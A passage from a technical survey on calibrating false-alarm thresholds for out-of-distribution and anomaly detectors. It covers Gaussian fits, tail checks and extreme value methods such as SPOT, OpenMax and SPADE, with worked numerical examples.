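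Mixtures of Gaussians lie between the two approaches, since several components can fit shapes that a single Gaussian cannot. But there is too little data to estimate a full covariance for every component, just as there is for every class. Müller and Hein note that attempts to add such mixtures to already trained networks at ImageNet scale had not succeeded.

The nearest-neighbour method doesn't provide a formula for the distribution of its distances among ID inputs, so the threshold has to be set from the scores of held-out ID inputs. Training vectors are unsuitable because each one is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Even after excluding these self-matches, training vectors may score lower than new ID inputs, as they do with the Mahalanobis distance.

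## Thresholds read from a curve fitted to the scores

Even when a score has no known distribution, as with nearest-neighbour distances, an engineer can fit a curve to the scores and calculate a threshold from the curve. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the anomaly scores of some held-out ID inputs.
2. Choose a family of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and estimate its parameters from the scores.
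3. Choose the nominal rate α.
4. Put the threshold where a share α of the fitted distribution lies above it.

If F̂ is the fitted cumulative distribution function, the threshold is λ = F̂⁻¹(1 − α). For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, this becomes

λ = m + z·s,

with z = 1.645 for a nominal rate of 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3 for 0.135% (the three-sigma rule).

The method needs little data. If the scores are Gaussian, a fit to 100 of them typically puts the three-sigma threshold between 2.77 and 3.23 true standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate between 0.06% and 0.28%. Counting the largest scores in a sample of 100 could not locate a threshold that is exceeded so rarely.

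The number of inputs is a better guide to choosing α than convention, which is often used instead. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, start from the number of alerts a computer-security team can handle. Their test system produced about 4,650 scores a minute, so a limit of one alert a minute requires α = 1/4,650, or about 0.02%. That setting produced 0.64 alerts a minute, compared with about 14 for a conventional three-sigma value, rounded to 0.3%.

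### What a Gaussian threshold does to other distributions

The table shows the actual false-alarm rates when the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly and only the shape is wrong.

| Distribution of the ID scores | Mean + 1.645 SD (nominal 5%) | Mean + 2.326 SD (nominal 1%) | Mean + 3 SD (nominal 0.135%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.135% |
| Exponential | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
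| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 5.0% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.51% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.69% |
| 1 − confidence, with confidence Beta(9.5, 0.5) | 7.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Uniform | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the scores are lognormal with σ = 1, meaning that their logarithm is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The Gaussian threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then almost exactly right, but the one for 0.135% gives 13 times as many false alarms as intended. Testing only the 5% threshold would not reveal this error.

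Heavy tails can make the false alarm rate higher or lower than the nominal rate. Rare, very large scores raise the chance of exceeding a distant threshold, but they also increase the standard deviation, which moves the threshold further out. For the t distribution, the two effects cancel at a nominal rate of about 1.8%, where the error changes direction. The lognormal with σ = 2 has a much heavier tail than the one with σ = 1 but produces fewer false alarms at every threshold in the table.

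The Beta row represents a classifier's confidence, which cannot exceed 1 and is usually close to it. Beta(9.5, 0.5) has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.066, so the three-sigma rule flags every input with a confidence below 0.753. It flags 2.2% of ID inputs, 16 times the nominal rate. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put over a fifth of its values above 1.

The score in the uniform row has no tails. Its largest possible value is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a three-sigma detector never raises an alarm on it.

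### Cantelli's worst case

Cantelli's inequality gives a limit for any shape. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P( S ≥ μ + kσ ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

At k = 3 the limit is 10%, or 74 times the Gaussian figure. A distribution in which 90% of ID inputs score 0 and 10% score 10 reaches this limit. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so the threshold is 10 and the detector flags the 10% of inputs that score 10. For distributions with a single peak, a sharper inequality lowers the limit to 4.4%.

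Setting k = √(1/α − 1) in the inequality keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α whatever the shape of the score distribution. The threshold must then be 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for a rate of 5%, 9.9 for 1% and 27.2 for 0.135%. For the invented detector with exponential scores, the 0.135% threshold is 28.2. Only 6% of OOD inputs score that high, whereas a threshold at the true quantile of 6.6 catches 52%. The guarantee also requires the true mean and standard deviation, which are hard to estimate when scores are heavy-tailed, the case in which the guarantee is attractive.

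### DOC: a threshold for each class

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) used a Gaussian rule in *DOC*, an early method for text classifiers that have to reject documents from unknown classes. DOC gives each class its own output between 0 and 1 instead of a shared softmax. For the training documents of class k, this output p is mostly close to 1. Shu and colleagues treat these values as the left half of a Gaussian centred on 1 and supply the right half by mirroring each p to 2 − p. The standard deviation σ_k of the combined values satisfies

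σ_k² = average of (1 − p)² over the documents of class k,

and the class threshold is

t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_k).

The classifier rejects a document if every output falls below its own class's threshold.

Mirroring fixes the mean at 1 and avoids fitting a symmetric curve to one-sided values, but it doesn't make those values half-Gaussian. Under the half-Gaussian model, 0.27% of a class's documents would fall below 1 − 3σ_k. If the outputs follow the Beta distribution from the table, σ_k is 0.083 and 2.2% fall below the resulting threshold of 0.752. The actual false-alarm rate can be somewhat lower, because another class may still accept a document that falls below its own class's threshold.

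DOC often uses its minimum threshold of 0.5 instead of the one calculated from the Gaussian. It does so whenever σ_k exceeds 1/6, which happens if as few as 3% of a class's training documents get an output near 0. DOC also estimates σ_k from training documents, on which a network is usually more confident than on new ones, so the estimate is too small and the threshold too strict.

### GROOD: a Gaussian in two dimensions

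In *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) show that a single threshold on the logit rejects quite different shares of the images in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They designed their method, GROOD, to give every class the same rejection rate.

GROOD starts from the features of a large pre-trained image network and computes two numbers for each class. One is the logit of a simple linear classifier. The other is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from the class mean. The two complement each other: the logit tends to do better when OOD images come from new classes of the same kind, and the distance when the images look different altogether. GROOD fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to the pairs of numbers in each class. A second, very broad Gaussian centred on zero stands for OOD inputs. The detector compares the two densities,

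r(x) = p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD),

and rejects x when r(x) is at or below a cutoff μ. The cutoff for each class is the one at which the fitted ID Gaussian has a share α in the rejection region. If both densities were correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of classical statistics says that no other rule with this false-alarm rate would catch more OOD inputs.

The rejection rate is correct only if the ID Gaussian is accurate. Vojíř and colleagues say that the Gaussian holds reasonably well across many tasks, except when a class consists of several clusters. However, they report AUROC and FPR95, not the actual rejection rates at the chosen α. They use only two dimensions partly because some classes have 100 examples or fewer.

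Heavy tails are as hard to spot in two dimensions as in one. Suppose the broad OOD density is flat, so GROOD accepts everything inside an ellipse around the class mean. If the pairs follow a two-dimensional t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ellipse for a nominal 5% rejects 5.4% of ID inputs, but the ellipse for a nominal 0.135% rejects 1.9%, 14 times the nominal rate.

### Averages of many parts

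The Gaussian threshold has a mathematical justification when a score is an average of many independent parts. Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning*, study detectors that apply a trained network to n independent measurements and average its outputs. If a single output has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ when no target is present, the threshold is

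λ = μ₀ + z·σ₀/√n.

By the central limit theorem, the false-alarm rate approaches α as n grows. Braca and colleagues report that the rate is close to α for realistic values of n.

How large n must be depends on α, because the central limit theorem's normal approximation becomes accurate in the centre of the distribution first and in the far tail last. The three-sigma rule has a nominal false alarm rate of 0.135%. If each output follows an exponential distribution, the actual rate is 1.8% for a single output, 0.67% for an average of 10, 0.28% for 100 and 0.17% for 1,000. An average of 100 outputs thus has about twice the nominal rate under this rule, but at a nominal 5% its actual rate is already 5.5%.

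Dependence between the parts slows this down further. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, work with a normalizing flow and measure how strongly an image would change the parameters of each layer if the network trained on it. The logarithm of this quantity is approximately Gaussian for ID images in each layer. They standardize it to zₗ, using layer l's mean and standard deviation σₗ, and add up the Gaussian negative log-likelihoods:

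S = ½ · Σₗ [ zₗ² + log(2πσₗ²) ].

The total has a right-skewed distribution, which Montazeran and Köthe attribute to the high correlation between adjacent layers.

S is skewed because it adds squares, each of which is skewed, and correlation between layers stops the skewness from averaging out. Correlation alone would not skew the total, since a sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian however strongly they correlate. With 50 independent layers, S has a skewness of 0.4, and the three-sigma rule gives 0.45% false alarms. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the skewness rises to 2.8 and the false-alarm rate to 2.2%. In that case, a chi-squared threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on the assumption that the layers are independent would flag about 16% of ID inputs.

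None of this necessarily affects the ranking. When Montazeran and Köthe trained the flow on small ImageNet images and scored images in groups of five, AUROC was 100% for all four OOD datasets.

### Skewed curves and logarithms

Skewed scores can be handled by fitting a skewed curve to them or a Gaussian to their logarithms. In *Distribution-Aware Outlier Detection in High Dimensions*, Zhou, Hodge and colleagues (2025) fitted 17 families of distributions to nearest-neighbour distances from 23 datasets. They judged each fit by the R² of its QQ plot, which is 100% when the points lie exactly on a straight line. A skew-normal distribution fitted to the logarithms did best, with an average R² of 98% on one group of datasets and 97% on the other.

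An R² of 97% is weak evidence that a threshold is accurate. Lognormal scores with σ = 0.25 have an R² of 97% against a Gaussian, but the three-sigma rule gives 0.84% false alarms on them, six times the nominal rate. R² depends on all the points in the plot, and the few beyond the threshold barely affect it.

Choosing the right skewed family is difficult for the same reason. The next table compares a gamma distribution with shape parameter 4, which has a skewness of 1, with a lognormal that has the same mean and standard deviation. It gives the actual false-alarm rates when the engineer fits the wrong curve by matching the mean and standard deviation.

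| Scores follow | Engineer fits | At nominal 5% | At nominal 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Gaussian | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Lognormal | Gaussian | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Gamma | Lognormal | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Lognormal | Gamma | 5.1% | 0.37% |

Both skewed curves are clearly better than the Gaussian. At 5%, the choice between them makes almost no difference, but at 0.135% the wrong choice produces either a fifth or nearly three times the intended number of false alarms. Taking logarithms can also overcorrect, as it did for the second engineer's exponential scores.

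Zhou and colleagues also argue that a fitted curve improves the ranking. They score each input by its tail probability under the curve and prove that a score based on the true distribution beats the nearest-neighbour distance. But the proof applies the distribution function to the data point itself, on a line where larger values are more anomalous, while their detector applies it to the distance. A strictly monotonic function of the distance ranks inputs exactly as the distance does. The results are consistent with this. On the first group of datasets, the best family averaged an AUROC of 87.56%, and the raw distances averaged 87.53% and 87.66%, depending on the distance measure. Small differences can still arise from rounding or from the number of neighbours, which they chose separately for each method to maximize AUROC. A fitted curve may provide a better threshold, but they don't report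 false-alarm rates.

### Two expected alerts, over sixty observed

Bridges and colleagues tested a Gaussian threshold by counting alerts. They define the p-value of an observation as the total probability, under the fitted model, of all outcomes that are no more likely than it. If N observations really come from the model, the expected number with a p-value of at most α is

E[number of alerts] ≤ α·N,

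and for a Gaussian the two sides are equal. A persistent excess therefore means that the model doesn't fit.

They applied this to GraphPrints, an existing detector for office network traffic. GraphPrints describes each 31-second interval by counting small patterns of connections between computers. It fits a multivariate Gaussian to the first 150 vectors of counts, then scores the next 200 one at a time, refitting after each. At α = 1%, it should have raised two alerts but raised more than 60. The number of alerts was far above the expected number at all small values of α.

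Bridges and colleagues conclude that the data have much thicker tails than a Gaussian. The excess shows that the threshold was wrong, but thick tails aren't the only possible cause. GraphPrints leaves out the most extreme 15% of the vectors when it fits the Gaussian, to protect the fit from hidden attacks, and Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result less surprising. For a single Gaussian variable, this trimming alone would raise the rate from 1% to about 6% unless the software corrected for it. Estimating a covariance matrix from so few vectors adds to the excess, as it did for the Mahalanobis distance. The traffic also contained some real anomalies, including BitTorrent file sharing, so not every alert was false.

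### Scores from a gravitational-wave detector

*DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) looks for unusual disturbances in data from LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States. The software turns each 32-second segment into an image of frequency against time, divides it into 1,369 patches and compares these with a library of reference patches. The score is the average novelty of the 68 least familiar patches.

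This score selects the most extreme parts of each image, and the patches in one image are not independent, so there is little reason to expect a Gaussian distribution. Cirfeta found strong asymmetry and heavy tails in a background sample of 150,000 segments, and the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected normality with a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰. Cirfeta therefore used the 99th percentile of the background scores as the threshold.

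A tiny p-value from such a large sample does not measure the size of the problem. With 150,000 scores, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.006, so even a skewness of 0.05 would be overwhelmingly significant. Yet it would raise the three-sigma rate only from 0.135% to about 0.16%. Cirfeta describes the skewness and kurtosis as far from zero but gives no values, so it is impossible to work out how wrong a Gaussian threshold would have been. (These results come from the paper's first version, which Cirfeta keeps as a historical record after finding a preprocessing error that affected 1.6% of the segments in a later catalogue.)

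### DetectViT: nearly Gaussian scores, too many false alarms

Some scores do come close to a Gaussian. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors in vision transformers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and triggers with a special pattern in the image. Clean images serve as the ID inputs here. DetectViT computes two scores from the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each part of the image. One measures how similar the weights are across the network's parallel attention heads, and the other measures how unevenly the heads concentrate. The detector flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

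Huang and colleagues give the false-alarm rate of this rule as under 0.15% and tested whether the main score was Gaussian for each of four attacks. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic W was at least 0.989 for three of them and 0.918 for the fourth, TrojViT. The first column of figures below gives the percentage of clean scores more than three standard deviations from their mean on either side, which would be 0.27% for a Gaussian. The other columns give measured false-alarm rates.

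| Attack | Clean scores beyond 3 SD | Main score, three-sigma rule | Either score, three-sigma rule | Either score, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.21% | 0.54% | 1.58% | 4.29% |
| TrojViT | 0.91% | 4.22% | 5.94% | 5.14% |
| BadCLIP | 0.39% | 0.02% | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| BadVision | 0.32% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 6.32% |

For three attacks, the scores are close enough to a Gaussian distribution to use the three-sigma rule. TrojViT has over three times as many extreme scores as a Gaussian would, although Huang and colleagues describe its tail as unaffected.

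But the measured rates are mostly far above 0.15%, and the shape of the score distribution explains little of the excess. On BadVision, at most 0.32% of clean scores lie more than three standard deviations above their own mean, yet the detector flags 3.00% because its threshold uses the mean and standard deviation of other images. Huang and colleagues assume that users have no clean images from the network's own domain, so they calibrate on 128 photographs from iNaturalist. Replacing these with 128 food photographs raised the rate for BadCLIP from 0.17% to 8.52%. Using two scores can also raise the false alarm rate, but for Gaussian scores this would at most double the nominal rate to 0.27%.

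Huang and colleagues also compared the three-sigma rule with the 99th percentile of the same calibration scores. The three-sigma rule had the lower false-alarm rate on three of the four attacks, which they count in its favour. The comparison is uneven, because the nominal false-alarm rate per score is 1% for the percentile and 0.135% for the three-sigma rule. A fair test of the Gaussian assumption would compare the percentile with the mean plus 2.326 standard deviations, which has the same nominal rate. Both thresholds detected nearly the same share of backdoored images, because the scores of clean and backdoored images lie far apart.

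### Checking the fit in the tail

Common tests of fit mostly measure agreement near the centre. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted one. If 1.8% of scores exceed a threshold where the fit predicts 0.135%, the gap at that point is only 0.017. With 1,000 scores, the test rejects a fitted Gaussian at the 5% level only when the largest gap exceeds about 0.028, so this error alone would not lead to rejection. Counting the scores above the threshold would reveal the error, because there would be 18 instead of the expected one or two.

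The most direct check is therefore to count how many new ID scores exceed the threshold. These scores must not have been used to fit the curve, and they should come from the kind of input that the detector will receive in use. With N scores, the expected count is αN, and its standard deviation is about √(αN) if the scores are independent.

Repeating the count at several nominal rates α helps reveal a poorly fitted tail. Of 10,000 lognormal scores with σ = 1, about 495 exceed the Gaussian threshold that should flag 500, about 288 exceed the one that should flag 100, and about 181 exceed the one that should flag 13.5. The ratio of actual to expected counts rises from 1.0 to 2.9 and then to 13. A ratio that grows as α shrinks indicates a tail heavier than the fitted one, even if the first count is close to the expected number.

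A QQ plot shows the same thing if it enlarges the top few per cent of the scores, but the last few points are individually unreliable. The highest of 1,000 scores can easily lie between the 99.7% and the 99.995% quantile of the true distribution. A steady bend over the top 20 or 50 points is therefore better evidence of a poor fit than one point far from the line. An engineer who tries several families and keeps the one with the best tail needs a third set of scores for the final count, because that family may have fitted the second set by luck.

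The number of scores limits how small a false-alarm rate an engineer can check. If 13 or 14 of 10,000 scores exceed a threshold with a nominal rate of 0.135%, the true rate could still be about 0.22% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If none exceed it, the rate could be as high as 0.03%. Confirming a rate of one in a million, like the one Tailanian and colleagues used for leather, would take about three million scores with no false alarms. An engineer with enough scores for this check could set the threshold by counting, without fitting a curve. With fewer scores, the threshold depends on extrapolating a curve whose parameters come mostly from ordinary scores. Methods based on extreme value theory are meant to reduce this problem by fitting only the largest scores.

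## Models of the tail alone: extreme value theory

The false-alarm rate at a threshold depends only on the ID scores above it. A curve that fits the bulk of the scores badly does no harm as long as it fits the top. For any level u below the threshold λ,

P(S > λ) = P(S > u) · P(S > λ | S > u).

If several hundred calibration scores exceed u, counting them is enough to estimate the first factor, the probability that a score exceeds u. Only the second factor, the probability that a score above u also exceeds a higher threshold, needs a model. Extreme value theory supplies one whose form is nearly the same whatever the distribution of the scores.

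### Two limit theorems

In *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) trace the theory to Leonard Tippett's observation that the weakest fibre in a cotton thread determined its strength. Tippett and the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out how the extremes of many independent values behave.

Their theorem, which Boris Gnedenko later completed, concerns block maxima. Split the scores into blocks and keep the largest score in each. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down as the blocks grow, its limit is

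G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. This is a Fréchet distribution for ξ > 0 and a reversed Weibull distribution for ξ < 0. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z−μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution. The result resembles the central limit theorem, with maxima in place of averages.

The second theorem, due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, concerns excesses over a high level. Under the same condition, as u rises,

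P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. It has the same ξ as the block maxima, and its scale σ depends on u.

| Shape | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Heavy: the probability of exceeding s falls like s^(−1/ξ) | Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/3) |
| ξ = 0 | Unbounded in these examples, but falls faster than any power of s | Exponential, Gaussian, lognormal |
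| ξ < 0 | Stops at u − σ/ξ | Uniform (ξ = −1); 1 − confidence, with confidence Beta(9.5, 0.5) (ξ = −0.11) |

Extrapolating beyond the observed data always requires an assumption. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) consider the condition behind these theorems mild, since most well-known distributions satisfy it.

### A threshold for one false alarm in 100,000

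Suppose N_u of n calibration scores exceed u. Solving the first equation for λ gives the peaks-over-threshold formula that Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use:

λ = u + (σ/ξ) · [ (N_u/(αn))^ξ − 1 ],

or λ = u + σ·ln(N_u/(αn)) when ξ = 0.

The invented detector's ID scores are exponential with mean 1, and its OOD scores are exponential with mean 10. If the engineer fits the top 500 of 10,000 ID scores and wants a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, then u is about 3.0, σ is 1 and N_u/(αn) is 5,000. The table keeps u and σ fixed and changes only the shape parameter. Its third column gives the actual rate for these ID scores, whose true shape parameter is 0.

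| Shape parameter used | Threshold | False alarms per 100,000 ID inputs | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.1 | 84 | 49% |
| 0 | 11.5 | 1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 25.5 | under 0.00001 | 8% |

Raising the shape parameter from 0 to 0.2 more than doubles the threshold and cuts detections by three quarters. If the true shape is 0.2 but the engineer uses 0, the detector raises 35 false alarms per 100,000 inputs.

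In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), Belzile and Davison give the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ as (1 + ξ)²/N_u. With 500 scores and ξ = 0, the standard error is 0.045, small enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0. But the uncertainty in σ and ξ gives the threshold a standard error of 1.3. The threshold's 95% range is about 9 to 14, and across that range the actual false-alarm rate falls from thirteen times the nominal rate to a thirteenth of it. These calculations assume that the tail is generalized Pareto.

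### SPOT: updating the tail as scores arrive

Siffer and colleagues built a streaming detector, SPOT, on this formula. It calibrates on about 1,000 values, sets u at their 98% quantile and calculates λ. It then flags any new value above λ and leaves it out of the fit. If a value falls between u and λ, SPOT adds it to the excesses and refits. A value below u only raises the count n.

With 1,000 values, the first fit has just 20 excesses, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.22, as large as the change from 0 to 0.2 in the example. The fit improves as more values arrive, and on simulated Gaussian noise the threshold error shrank as the number of values grew.

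Leaving flagged values out of the fit protects it from real anomalies, but it also removes the largest ID values. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, with u at the 98% quantile, about one in twenty new excesses over u is left out. That makes the fitted tail too short and the threshold too low.

A variant called DSPOT subtracts a moving average first, so it assumes a stable distribution only for deviations from the recent level. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper limit stayed too high after the peaks' behaviour changed, because DSPOT keeps every earlier peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent ones.

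On recorded internet traffic, SPOT with a nominal rate of 1 in 10,000 caught 86% of the attack traffic, with under 4% false alarms. The nominal rate can't be compared directly with the measured false-alarm rate, because the nominal rate applies to 50-millisecond windows, whereas the measured rate counts individual connections. When SPOT flags a window, it flags every connection in it.

In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) use tail fits for a different goal, which is to find the threshold with the fewest total errors of both kinds. They train a network to reconstruct an image from its features and a class label, but to do so badly when the label is wrong. Reconstruction errors with the right label stand in for ID inputs, and those with a wrong label stand in for OOD inputs. They fit one generalized Pareto distribution to the upper tail of the right-label errors and another to the lower tail of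 the wrong-label errors, then search for the best threshold given an assumed share of OOD inputs. Their formula omits the factor P(S > u) for both tails, which is harmless only if the two tails contain equal shares of their groups.

### OpenMax: a tail for every class

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) brought extreme value theory into deep-network classifiers with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax with a version that has an extra "unknown" class. In OpenMax, the tail model helps to build the score itself.

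1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Compute the distance of each of these images from the class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the largest logits. If the image lies at distance D_k from the average of class k, compute the Weibull probability F_k = 1 − exp(−((D_k − τ_k)/s_k)^κ_k), where τ_k, s_k and κ_k are the fitted shift, scale and shape.
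4. Move a share of each of these logits to the unknown class. For the class with the i-th largest logit, the share is F_k·(10 − i)/10.
5. Apply the softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a cutoff.

(The published algorithm has exp(−…) in place of 1 − exp(−…) in step 4. Taken literally, it would move the logits of familiar images to "unknown", contrary to the description in the text.)

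If the largest logit is 12 and F_k is 0.95, 10.3 moves to the unknown class and 1.7 stays with the original class. Lower-ranked classes contribute too, except the tenth, whose share is always zero. Suppose an image is close to the average of its own class, so F_k is 0 for that class. If the image is far from the averages of the next two classes, whose logits are 8 and 7, those two alone add 11.3 to the unknown class's logit, almost enough to beat the correct class.

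OpenMax is only loosely linked to the theorems, because the 20 largest distances of a class are excesses over a level, and the limit distribution for such excesses is a generalized Pareto distribution. Vignotto and Engelke (2018) make the same criticism of a related method, the Extreme Value Machine, in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*. F_k is also not a false-alarm probability, since it describes only the 20 most distant images. In a class with 1,000 correctly classified training images, about 0.1% of them lie beyond the distance at which F_k = 0.95. OpenMax combines several such numbers in its final decision, so it has no nominal false-alarm rate.

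Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 ID images, 15,000 images from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the softmax with its best cutoff. Its advantage was mostly in rejecting fooling images. Bendale and Boult recommend using some OOD images to choose the tail size, the number of classes and the cutoff.

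The tail size affects the quality of the fit and, in effect, acts as a second alarm threshold. A larger tail starts closer to the class average, so more ordinary images get an F_k above zero. When Bendale and Boult increased the tail size from 10 to 50, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more ID images, and overall performance fell at sizes above 20.

Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a later large-scale comparison in which OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine did worse than some simple baselines.

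### Two classifiers from 2018

Vignotto and Engelke object that the Extreme Value Machine uses the distances between known classes to infer where unknown classes lie. It also has no procedure for choosing a false-alarm rate. They propose two classifiers that use only the distances from a new input to the training data.

The first, the GPD classifier, sorts these distances as D₁ ≤ D₂ ≤ … and computes

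ξ̂ = −(1/k) · Σ ln(D_{k+1}/Dᵢ), summed over the k nearest points.

The classifier computes an estimate ξ̂ of the shape parameter of the negated distances from an input to its nearest training points. Around an ID input with p features, the number of training points within a small distance r grows like r^p, and ξ̂ tends to −1/p. Around an input outside the region of the training data, all the nearest distances approach the same positive value, and ξ̂ tends to 0. If the input passes this test, the classifier estimates the radius of the ball around it that would contain a share 1/n of the ID distribution, and rejects the input if the radius is too large.

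Vignotto and Engelke set the two cutoffs by scoring each training point in turn as if it were new and taking empirical quantiles of those scores. They use extreme value theory to compute the scores but not to set the cutoffs.

Their second method, the GEV classifier, does use a parametric threshold. It computes the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour and fits a reversed Weibull distribution to the negated distances. It flags a new input if, under the fitted distribution, the probability of a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the input's is below α. The theorem supports a Weibull distribution around any one point, but the scale of that distribution depends on how dense the data are there. Points in sparse regions are farther from their nearest neighbours, so the pooled distances can have a heavier tail than a single Weibull, and the false-alarm rate can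 exceed α.

On simulated data with two features, where the unknown class lay fairly close to one known class, the GPD classifier had an AUROC of 99.7%, the GEV classifier 99.9% and the Extreme Value Machine 85.3%. On thyroid data with 21 features and sick patients as the OOD inputs, the GPD classifier had an AUROC of 93.1%, the GEV classifier 89.7% and a one-class support vector machine, a standard novelty detector, 91.2%. Vignotto and Engelke chose the value of k that gave the best result on the thyroid data, which biases the 93.1% upward. They did not compare actual false-alarm rates with α. With hundreds of features, too few training points would probably lie near a new input for the theory to apply.

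### SPADE and its guarantee

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the features of modern networks. Its method, SPADE, divides each feature vector by its norm and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector of the same class. For each class, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the distances above a fixed level. The classifier abstains if a new input's distance from its predicted class exceeds the fitted 1 − τ quantile.

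The fit covers only the largest distances, so τ is a nominal false-alarm rate within that tail. If the tail is the top 5% of distances, τ = 1% corresponds to an overall rate of 0.05%.

The guarantee concerns adversarial images. It assumes that changing an image by ε moves its feature vector by at most C·ε, for some constant C. Let q be the distance at which SPADE abstains for the predicted class, and let Q be a distance that separates training images of the true class from those of the predicted class with probability at least 1 − τ. An attacker starts from a training image and gets it misclassified. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, either SPADE abstains or the attacker has changed the image by at least

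ε ≥ (Q − q)/C.

This follows from the triangle inequality. To avoid abstention, the altered image must be within q of the wrong class, while the original was at least Q away. If Q is 0.9, q is 0.5 and C is 10, an attack smaller than 0.04 leads to abstention with probability at least 1 − τ.

The theorem requires that Q be larger than q, that C not be too large, and that the fitted quantiles be accurate. The proof uses the wrong-class training image nearest to the altered image, so a value of Q based on random pairs of images would be too large. The theorem doesn't cover OOD inputs, and SPADE accepts any OOD image whose features are near those of its predicted class.

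In tests with small attacks on CIFAR-10, SPADE had to reject 54% of clean images to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. If the guarantee had covered successful attacks of this size at τ = 5%, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have been enough.

The following AUROCs are for OOD detection on ImageNet with a ResNet, averaged over two sets of similar-looking OOD images and three sets of dissimilar ones.

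| Score | Similar OOD images | Dissimilar OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.6% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60.3% | 82.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1% | 89.0% |
| SPADE | 70.0% | 89.0% |

The tail model therefore doesn't improve the ranking over the distance it starts from. Atienza and colleagues suggest that this is because each class fit uses ten to a hundred times less data. But SPADE's performance on CIFAR-100 stayed stable when they discarded much of the training set, while that of the nearest-neighbour distance fell considerably.

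### Choosing where the tail begins

Raising the level u excludes more of the ordinary scores that the theorem doesn't describe, but it also leaves fewer scores to fit. If the engineer in the example fits the top 50 scores instead of the top 500, the standard error of the threshold rises from 1.3 to 2.1.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing u. One of the oldest relies on a property of the generalized Pareto distribution. If it holds above u, then for ξ < 1 the average excess over any higher level v is

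[σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

a straight line in v. The analyst plots the average excess against v and looks for the point where the line becomes straight. Siffer and colleagues considered automating this but found that it was less stable than a fixed quantile and tended to produce absurd values.

Using a fixed quantile, such as the top 2%, never removes the approximation error, because the theorem requires the fitted share of the data to shrink as the sample grows. Belzile and Davison also recommend at least 20 or so excesses, however large the sample. In their example of daily rainfall in Padua, the estimated shape ξ varied considerably with u, but the maximum likelihood estimate of the 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. Errors in scale and shape partly cancel, so the threshold λ is a better guide to stability than ξ.

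Convergence to the limit can be very slow. For Gaussian scores the limiting shape ξ is 0, but Belzile and Davison note that the shape is negative for all practical purposes. Fitting the top 5% of unlimited Gaussian data by matching the mean and variance of the excesses gives a shape of −0.13. The threshold for a rate of 1 in 100,000 is then 4.06 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.26, and the actual rate is 2.4 in 100,000. Fixing the shape at 0 is much worse, since it raises the threshold to 5.20 and lowers the rate to about 1 in 10 million. It is therefore better to estimate ξ than to use its limiting value, even when that value is known.

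### Outliers and repeated inputs

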